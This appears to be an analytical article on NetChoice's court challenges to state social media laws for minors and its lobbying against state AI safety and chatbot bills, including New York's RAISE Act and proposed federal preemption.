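NetChoice still counts *Moody* as a victory on its *Litigation Center* page. This is defensible because, although the Court sent the cases back, a majority said that a platform engages in expression when it selects and arranges other people's posts. The majority left open whether the same is true of a feed that responds only to what users click and watch.

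California's SB 976 restricts personalised feeds for minors. In September 2025 the Ninth Circuit declined to block the feed rules because NetChoice lacked standing to challenge them. The court applied strict scrutiny to the rule on like counts, which contradicts the earlier claim by Attorney General Rob Bonta's office that "SB 976 does not regulate speech". It applied only intermediate scrutiny to a default setting that limits who can see and reply to children's posts, and upheld that setting.

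Meta, Google and TikTok then had to argue about their own feeds. EPIC, which filed a brief supporting California, later reported that a judge had rejected the three companies' claim that their addictive features were protected speech. It said companies are losing now that they must make "specific, factual claims" instead of relying on NetChoice's broader suits.

### Trial courts and appeals courts

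By September 2024 NetChoice had won preliminary injunctions in nine of the ten suits it had filed since 2021. That count is a poor guide to where those cases stand now, because it covers first rulings by trial judges, and appeals courts have since overturned several of them.

Trial judges have mostly continued to side with NetChoice. One permanently blocked an Arkansas age-verification law in March 2025, and the Louisiana ruling followed in December. Law360's *NetChoice v. Griffin et al* records two more injunctions in Arkansas. The first, in December 2025, blocked a ban on algorithms that could lead users to suicide, drug purchases, eating disorders or social media addiction. The second, in April 2026, blocked the state's new attempt at age verification.

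In November 2025 another judge blocked Colorado's social media warning notices. Beecher Local's *NetChoice scores legal win in social media warning lawsuit* (2025) quotes Taske as saying that the government cannot make private speakers adopt its position on "important and controversial topics". A court blocked Virginia's one-hour limit in February 2026.

Appeals courts have been less receptive. The Eleventh Circuit, which ruled for Georgia, also reversed an injunction against Florida's restrictions in autumn 2026, according to Law360's *11th Circ. Says Fla. Can Enforce Social Media Teen Ban*. But NetChoice has also won appeals. The Fifth Circuit kept the central requirement of a Texas law blocked in 2026. The Sixth Circuit threw out a trial judge's refusal to block Tennessee's parental-consent law, as MediaPost's *Tech Group Can Seek To Block Tennessee Social Media Law, Court Says* (2026)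 reports.

| Law | Most important recent ruling | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Arkansas, first age-verification law | Trial court, March 2025 | Permanently blocked |
| Louisiana, age verification | Trial court, December 2025 | Permanently blocked |
| Colorado, health notices | Trial court, November 2025 | Blocked during the case |
| Virginia, one-hour limit | Trial court, February 2026 | Blocked during the case |
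| Nebraska, age checks and consent | Trial court, June 2026 | Blocked, except the parents' dashboard |
| Texas, HB 18 | Fifth Circuit, 2026 | Central requirement still blocked |
| Tennessee, parental consent | Sixth Circuit, August 2026 | NetChoice may seek an injunction again |
| Ohio, parental consent | Sixth Circuit, June 2026 | Upheld, but on hold |
| Mississippi, age verification | Supreme Court, August 2025 | Enforceable during the case |
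| California, SB 976 | Ninth Circuit, September 2025 | Enforceable against most services, except on like counts |
| California, design code | Ninth Circuit, March 2026 | Partly enforceable |
| Florida, children's accounts | Eleventh Circuit, autumn 2026 | Enforceable |
| Georgia, parental consent | Eleventh Circuit, October 2026 | Enforceable |

Similar laws have fared differently from state to state. Georgia, for example, can now require parental consent for younger teenagers' accounts, but Nebraska can't.

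The Supreme Court gave states some help in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (June 2025), which upheld a Texas law requiring pornography sites to verify their users' ages. The Court applied intermediate scrutiny, so challengers can no longer assume that an age check fails just because it burdens adults. But the case concerned material that minors have no right to see, whereas most of what is on Instagram or YouTube is lawful for a 15-year-old.

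Justice Brett Kavanaugh joined the *Paxton* majority. Two months later he wrote that Mississippi's law was "likely unconstitutional", but he agreed to leave it in force because NetChoice had not shown that the balance of harms favoured blocking it. Mississippi has since been able to enforce the law for more than a year, an effect of delay that critics seldom mention.

### Ohio's law from 2023 to 2026

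Ohio is the best example of what critics mean by delay. In 2023 it passed a law requiring social media and gaming companies to get verifiable parental consent before anyone under 16 could use their services. The law's start date was 15 January 2024, according to JURIST's *US federal appeals court restores Ohio social media restrictions for minors*. The case then went as follows:

- **January 2024:** NetChoice sued ten days before the start date, and the trial court quickly suspended the law.
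- **June 2024:** The two sides finished their written arguments for a final judgment.
- **16 April 2025:** The trial court struck the law down.
- **12 May 2025:** Ohio appealed. It filed its opening brief in August, and NetChoice replied in October.
- **18 June 2026:** The Sixth Circuit reversed by two votes to one.
- **5 August 2026:** It refused to reconsider, as MediaPost's *Court Refuses To Reconsider Ohio Parental Consent Law* (2026) reports.
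- **17 August 2026:** It put its ruling on hold so that NetChoice could petition the Supreme Court. The hold is in the Sixth Circuit's *NetChoice, LLC v. David Anthony Yost* (2026).

In late October NetChoice was still preparing its petition, according to MediaPost's *NetChoice To SCOTUS* (2026). By then, 33 months had passed since the law's start date. A child who turned 14 on that date turned 16 in January 2026, so the law will never apply to them.

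NetChoice caused the delay by suing and prolonged it by asking for the hold, but judges spent more than half of the 33 months considering arguments that the parties had largely finished making. The trial court took nearly ten months after the last briefs, and the Sixth Circuit took more than eight months after NetChoice filed its brief. If the law is valid, the wait denied many young teenagers a protection that Ohio was entitled to give them, but if it is void, the injunction spared them an unlawful restriction.

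The three judges in *NetChoice, LLC v. Yost* (2026) each wrote a separate opinion. Eric Clay wrote the lead opinion, Alice Batchelder agreed only with the result, and Kevin Ritz dissented. Clay's reasoning therefore carries less authority than a majority opinion would, though press reports often call it the majority.

Clay thought NetChoice was the wrong party to assert children's rights, but he applied strict scrutiny anyway and held that the law passed. ABA Journal's *Ohio restrictions on kids' use of social media restored by court* quotes him calling parental consent a "marginal burden" aimed at children who accept platforms' terms without supervision. He distinguished *Brown* by saying that California's studies of video games had been weak, while Ohio could cite the Surgeon General and researchers who saw a "potentially significant connection" between social media and harms such as depression.

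Mike Masnick, who had supported NetChoice's California suit, attacked the ruling on his site Techdirt, in a post collected in Masnick and Gellis's *Netchoice stories*. He argues that the Surgeon General's report, by its own account, has no causal evidence of harm and that it describes benefits too, especially for gay and transgender teenagers whose parents disapprove of them. He also objects that Clay dismissed in one sentence the problem of verifying a parent. A platform would have to work out who a child's parent is, and perhaps who has custody, without collecting much private information.

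Masnick's point about causation is strong. In *Brown*, the Supreme Court faulted California for failing to show a direct causal link, and a "potentially significant connection" isn't one either. Clay's better argument is that the evidence on video games suggested tiny effects, no different from those of other violent media, whereas NetChoice had not shown that other media harm children as social media may. But under strict scrutiny the state has to justify its law, so it is odd to fault NetChoice for a gap in its evidence. Ritz would have upheld the trial court's decision but limited the injunction to NetChoice's members, which would have let Ohio enforce the law against other companies.

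NetChoice said the Ohio ruling went against a "clear national consensus", according to CBS News' *Court orders Ohio restrictions on kids' use of social media restored*. The claim was exaggerated even in June, when Mississippi was already enforcing its law, and the Florida and Georgia rulings have since made it harder to defend.

### The lawsuits of autumn 2026

NetChoice filed several new challenges in the autumn. It is contesting a California law that will soon require mental-health warnings on social media, arguing that the state is making platforms "act as a mouthpiece", according to Law360's *NetChoice Seeks To Halt Calif. Social Media Warning Law*. Its 13 November suit against New York makes the same objection to that state's warning-label law. Bloomberg Law's *NY Gov. Hochul Signs Bill Requiring Social Media Warning Labels* (2025) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul, a Democrat, signed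 the law in December 2025. The Colorado injunction gives NetChoice a useful precedent in both cases, although it does not bind judges in either state.

On 24 November NetChoice sued over New York's SAFE for Kids Act and Vermont's design code. The New York law's rules on feeds and overnight alerts are due to take effect on 25 January 2027, and Vermont's code is due to take effect at the start of that year. Iorio told EPIC that "repeating the same losing arguments" is not a winning strategy. That is a fair criticism of NetChoice's attempts to block entire design codes, but not of its year as a whole, since it won injunctions in Virginia, Arkansas and Nebraska. New York and Vermont are both in the Second Circuit, which did not decide any of the appeals described above.

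NetChoice is not part of another big California case, in which Meta, TikTok and Google are challenging AB 1709, a ban on addictive features for children that takes effect in January (Lecher, 2026, *California’s new teen social media law challenged in court*). After the Ninth Circuit's ruling on standing, companies have good reason to bring such cases in their own names. In Vermont, where the deadline is among the closest, the judge has about five weeks from the filing of NetChoice's suit to decide whether to block the code before it takes effect.

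## Criticism of NetChoice's work against AI laws

The critics' third charge is that NetChoice is now obstructing AI laws as it obstructed social media laws. Unlike with social media laws, NetChoice did not appear to have sued over any AI law by early December 2026, so its work on AI legislation has been lobbying. It has also filed amicus briefs in disputes over how companies train AI models. NetChoice says it backed Anthropic's appeal in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, and CCIA (2026) reports that it filed a joint brief with NetChoice in another training case in August.

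NetChoice has lobbied against two main kinds of AI bill. One kind covers the most advanced ("frontier") models and is meant to prevent disasters. The other covers chatbots and is mostly meant to protect children.

### New York's RAISE Act

The New York legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, sponsored by Assembly member Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes, in June 2025. According to Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*, the act covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power for training. They had to test their models, report safety incidents and publish a safety policy with protections that would "appropriately reduce the risk of critical harm". National Law Review's *The Coming Battle Over New York's RAISE Act* (2025) lists the harms legislators had in mind, including death or injury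 to more than 100 people, damage above $1 billion and help with making biological or chemical weapons.

The Act also barred developers from releasing a model if their own tests showed an "unreasonable risk" of such harm. The attorney general could seek up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. According to *Guide to the RAISE Act*, private citizens could not sue under the Act.

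NetChoice opposed the bill before it passed, signing a joint industry letter in May 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tech Groups Target NY AI Measure to Curb Public Safety Risks* (2025). On 17 June its policy director asked Governor Kathy Hochul to veto it. *Veto request for New York Senate Bill S6953B* (Hedger, 2025) argued first that AI services operate nationwide, so a patchwork of state laws would be an "untenable compliance nightmare". Bores and Gounardes agree that a federal standard would be better. But Gounardes told Transformer that Congress "can't seem to legislate its way out of a paper bag", and Bores said that "the optimal version is one that exists".

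Hedger also objected that the Act would make developers liable for other people's misuse, noting that carmakers are not liable when drivers speed. Gounardes had used cars to argue the opposite, asking whether parents would let a child ride in one with no seatbelt or airbags. Gounardes's comparison fits the Act better. Carmakers have to meet safety standards partly because some drivers will crash, and the Act similarly required developers to take precautions against misuse. It did not let crime victims sue the developer of the model the criminal used.

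The objection to vague standards is stronger. The Act relied on words such as "reasonable" and "appropriately", and Hedger said developers could not foresee every misuse of a general-purpose technology. Ranjit Singh of the think tank Data & Society told Transformer that much would depend on how the attorney general interpreted "reasonable", though he said many laws share this issue.

Hedger's last objection, compelled speech, came from NetChoice's case against the impact assessments in California's design code. Hedger said that requiring a company to describe how it reduces critical harm "creates the same First Amendment problem".

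NetChoice (2026) developed this argument in testimony against a similar Tennessee bill, SB 2171. It cited *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), in which the Supreme Court distrusted required disclosures that go beyond uncontroversial facts. NetChoice said that a plan defining thresholds for catastrophic risk expresses a company's judgement. Such plans do contain opinions, so the argument is serious. A state could reply that asking a company to describe its own procedures is less intrusive than making it repeat the government's message.

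The same testimony is less convincing about small firms. NetChoice described a Nashville startup with a dozen employees having to hire outside auditors, but its own summary says the bill applies to "large AI developers and chatbot providers".

Bores's main argument for the RAISE Act, as he told Transformer, was that companies had not kept the voluntary safety commitments they made to the White House in 2023. He said the state should set a "basic floor of safety" because competition tempts companies to take shortcuts. Supporters included labour groups, some investors and the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton. Transformer also cited polling in which 84% of New Yorkers backed the Act.

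### What Hochul signed

Hochul signed the Act on 19 December 2025, after legislators agreed to amend it. City & State New York's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) reports that she first proposed replacing its text with wording from a weaker California law, and that legislators negotiated some stronger measures back in. The legislature passed the amendment in March 2026.

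The table compares the two versions. The new revenue threshold comes from Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, the lower fines from IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, and the removal of the release ban from the encyclopedia article *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*.

| Provision | As passed in June 2025 | After the amendment |
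|---|---|---|
| Developers with the fullest duties | Over $100 million spent on training compute | Over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Models with an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No release | No ban on release |
| Maximum fines | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Start date | 90 days after signature | 1 January 2027 |

Some of these changes met NetChoice's objections. Berman and Oberfield (2025), in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI*, quote Hochul's view that the original bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", which is similar to Hedger's complaint about vagueness. Following California's model also reduced the differences between state laws. But the law still requires developers to publish safety frameworks, so if NetChoice is right about compelled speech, the amendment did not fix that problem.

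NetChoice's contribution to the result is hard to determine. Bloomberg Government's *Tech Groups Ramp Up Lobbying With NY Gov. Hochul on AI Measure* (2025) named it among the groups pressing Hochul to reject the bill. The American Innovators Network, backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, was more visible. Transformer found that the network had signed lobbying contracts worth more than $250,000 in New York in 2025 and spent over $100,000 on digital advertising against the RAISE Act and other bills.

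Some AI safety advocates said the amendments had watered the Act down, according to Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026), but the Tech Oversight Project (2025) celebrated the signing as a "key victory". The amendments also delayed the Act by about nine months, since the original version would have taken effect in March 2026.

### NetChoice's testimony on chatbots

NetChoice opposed at least four state chatbot bills in spring 2026. In March it testified against Connecticut's SB 5. NetChoice (2026) also objected to that bill's rules on frontier models and hiring. In April it testified against Minnesota's SF 4997, which NetChoice (2026) called "constitutionally suspect". In May it opposed two Illinois bills, HB 5044 and SB 316. It also criticised a federal bill, the CHATBOT Act, when the Senate Commerce Committee introduced it. NetChoice was responding to drafts, so any final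 versions may differ from the provisions below.

| Bill | Provisions at issue | Objections familiar from social media cases | Newer objections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connecticut SB 5 | Limits on AI companions for minors | Content-based rules, vague terms, age checks | The state would decide what counts as accurate in a conversation |
| Minnesota SF 4997 | No advice that would require a professional licence; a 72-hour lockout linked to self-harm | Content-based rules, age checks | Strict liability; monitoring of conversations |
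| Illinois HB 5044 | Liability even for careful providers | An overbroad definition | AI is not a "product" |
| Illinois SB 316 | Duties for AI companions; existing product-liability claims preserved | An overbroad definition, more data collection | Nobody can foresee all of a model's behaviour |
| Federal CHATBOT Act | Identity checks and proof of parenthood | Restricted access to lawful speech | None |

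NetChoice is open about how much it reuses its earlier arguments. In its *CHATBOTS Shouldn’t Be Legislative Vehicles for Government Censorship*, Amy Bos, the group's vice president of government affairs, said of the federal bill: "While the medium is newer, the censorious constitutional defect is not."

NetChoice also uses the threat of lawsuits to oppose AI bills, although it has not sued over one. In Connecticut it cited permanent injunctions it had won in Arkansas, Louisiana and Ohio, and told legislators that SB 5 would expose the state to "the same litigation risk and the same outcomes". The Sixth Circuit has since reversed the Ohio ruling.

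### Whether a chatbot's output is protected speech

The most important newer question is whether the First Amendment protects a chatbot's output. NetChoice told Connecticut that if the government cannot dictate what a newspaper prints or a platform hosts, it cannot dictate what an AI system communicates. It relied on *Moody v. NetChoice*, as it had in its 2025 testimony against a Texas AI bill.

*Moody* does not go that far, because it concerned platforms that select and arrange posts written by people, whereas a chatbot generates new text that no employee has read. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote separately in *Moody* that using AI to moderate posts might weaken the link between moderation and a person's expressive choices. In May 2025, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold at an early stage of the case that a chatbot's output was speech. She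 also let product-liability claims proceed. Her preliminary ruling does not bind other courts, but it shows that courts will not simply assume that NetChoice is right.

NetChoice's better argument is that users have a right to receive information, which does not depend on whether a machine can speak. Minnesota's bill would have restricted answers based on their content, by stopping chatbots from giving users "substantive" medical or legal advice even with a disclaimer. The argument is weaker against a rule on how long a company keeps chat logs, or one that requires it to tell users they are talking to a machine.

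### Strict liability

Strict liability makes a company pay for harm even if the company was not careless. NetChoice (2026) argued in its HB 5044 testimony that strict liability works for a brake pad, which stays the same after manufacture and fails in predictable ways, but not for a system whose output depends on each user's input. It said fraud and negligence law already covers companies that lie about their products or fail to take reasonable care.

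Supporters of strict liability argue from the same unpredictability that if a company with full access to its model cannot foresee what it will do, a 14-year-old user can't either, and the company is better placed to pay for harm or delay the release. The unpredictability also weakens NetChoice's newspaper comparison, because an editor knows what the paper will print. NetChoice can answer that developers make expressive choices when they train a model and set its limits, but that answer makes it harder to argue that they bear no responsibility for the results.

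HB 5044 seems to go further than product liability law, which normally requires a defect. As NetChoice describes the bill, a provider would be liable for an injury its chatbot caused, however careful the provider was. NetChoice reasonably asks what would happen if a user ignored warnings or misused the system.

NetChoice's objection to SB 316 is less reasonable. The clause it objected to only preserved remedies already available outside the bill, "including product liability actions". NetChoice (2026) said this would make it "economically impossible" to develop and deploy AI in Illinois. But preserving existing claims does not create new ones, and earlier the same month NetChoice had told Illinois legislators to rely on existing law, by which it meant fraud and negligence but apparently not product liability.

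### The moratorium and federal preemption

Many of NetChoice's objections would disappear if Congress preempted, or overrode, state AI laws. In 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation as part of a budget bill. Senators softened it into a condition on federal funding, then removed it in July by 99 votes to 1. Groups including Encode, Common Sense Media and Fairplay opposed the moratorium. NetChoice appears to have supported it, since it is in the Senate Commerce Committee's undated *List of Supporting Organizations*, which seems to concern the moratorium. The committee's *List of Supporting Organizations of Sen. Cruz's AI Framework* also includes NetChoice.

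President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 that called for a national framework and created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws. NetChoice applauded the order and used it to argue against state AI legislation. It told Tennessee legislators that SB 2171 would put them on a "collision course" with federal policy, and advised Connecticut to wait.

NetChoice was more candid about the limits of such measures in July 2026, when it commented on a Federal Trade Commission policy statement that the order had required. NetChoice (2026) said that non-binding guidance "cannot substitute for true legal preemption" and that a company relying on it against a state would have no viable defence. It called for Congress to pass an express preemption provision. By the same reasoning, Tennessee and Connecticut remained free to legislate until Congress acted or a court ruled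 against them.

Critics can fairly say that waiting for Congress suits NetChoice's members, especially as NetChoice has also opposed federal bills such as KOSA and the CHATBOT Act. A group can consistently want one national law and still oppose particular drafts. But as long as there is no federal law and the states hold off too, NetChoice's members have fewer rules to follow.

### The People-First Chatbot Bill

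In January 2026, three of NetChoice's opponents, EPIC, Fairplay and the Consumer Federation of America, published a chatbot bill. Winters, Williams and Bouffard (2026) say in *People-First Chatbot Bill* that they wrote it to "withstand constitutional challenges" after lawsuits from "industry groups". They do not name NetChoice, but the description plainly fits it.

Several choices in the text would make it harder to challenge than the Minnesota bill. It covers users of all ages, so most of its protections do not depend on an age check. It bars chatbots from implying that they have a professional licence, but does not ban advice on professional subjects. Many of its other rules restrict what companies may do with data, such as using chat logs to target advertisements. The required notice that a chatbot is not human states a fact, unlike a warning about disputed health effects.

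The provisions on liability and risk are more vulnerable to a legal challenge. Chatbots count as products, and providers are liable for injuries even if they "exercised all reasonable care". Companies must also assess and reduce risks of harm every month and publish information about their chatbots. NetChoice could compare these requirements to the assessments that the Ninth Circuit blocked in California, depending on what the attorney general's rules required.

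The bill also lets people sue companies over privacy, security and disclosure violations. This could limit NetChoice's usual tactic of seeking injunctions against attorneys general, because such an injunction does not ordinarily stop private plaintiffs from suing.

EPIC's *Broad, Diverse Coalition Backs New People-First Model Chatbot Bill* (2026) reports that more than 70 organisations endorsed the model bill. They included ParentsSOS, whose members lost children to online harms, and the Alliance for Secure AI, an AI safety group. Cheryl McCormick Brown of ParentsSOS said that social media companies had run an "uncontrolled experiment" on young people and that "we must not let history repeat". Legislators introduced the bill in Vermont, and Illinois's HB 5044 seems to borrow from it, since the chatbot definition NetChoice quoted is nearly identical. NetChoice has therefore already testified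 against much of the model's liability section.

### Criticism of NetChoice and of the wider industry

AI safety advocates rarely single out NetChoice. Bores complained to Transformer that "venture capital groups in California" were spending money to kill the RAISE Act. The Tech Oversight Project blamed Leading the Future, a political fund backed by Marc Andreessen of Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman of OpenAI. Gounardes came closer to the charge against NetChoice when he said he had not seen such intense lobbying since social media companies fought his earlier children's safety bill, but he too was describing the industry.

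Other critics focus on individual companies. NPR's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026) reports that companies are trying to write state safety rules that exempt some of their key products. EPIC backed a letter against an OpenAI ballot measure in California that, according to the signatories, would limit families' ability to sue. These complaints do not by themselves show what NetChoice did.

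OpenAI, a NetChoice member as of January 2026, has since differed from NetChoice on children's safety. It endorsed KOSA in May, as Snap and X had earlier, and its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, called the bill "a big and important step", according to *Blackburn, Blumenthal Announce OpenAI Endorsement of Kids Online Safety Act*, from Sen. Blackburn's office. OpenAI's membership therefore does not show that it agrees with all of NetChoice's testimony, and NetChoice's chatbot testimony includes a disclaimer to that effect.

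Elon Musk's company xAI, another NetChoice member, sued Colorado in its own name in April 2026 over the state's law on algorithmic discrimination, and the Justice Department moved to join the case about two weeks later. State AI laws could therefore stall in court even if NetChoice doesn't sue. In its July comments, NetChoice suggested a formal process for referring conflicting state laws to the Justice Department's task force.

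### Lawsuits that need no new statute

States can sue AI companies without waiting for AI legislation. In 2026, Kentucky sued the company behind Character.AI in the first state action against an AI chatbot, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026). Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, later sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over ChatGPT. In *Why Regulate Chatbots?*, Calvert (2026) expects the Florida complaint to guide other plaintiffs and show legislators which problems they might address.

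NetChoice has encouraged legislators to rely on existing law. In Connecticut, it cited an advisory from the state's attorney general explaining that consumer-protection law already covers deceptive uses of AI and allows penalties of up to $5,000 per violation. If an attorney general sues under existing law, NetChoice has no new statute to challenge in advance, and the company being sued has to answer evidence about its own chatbot.
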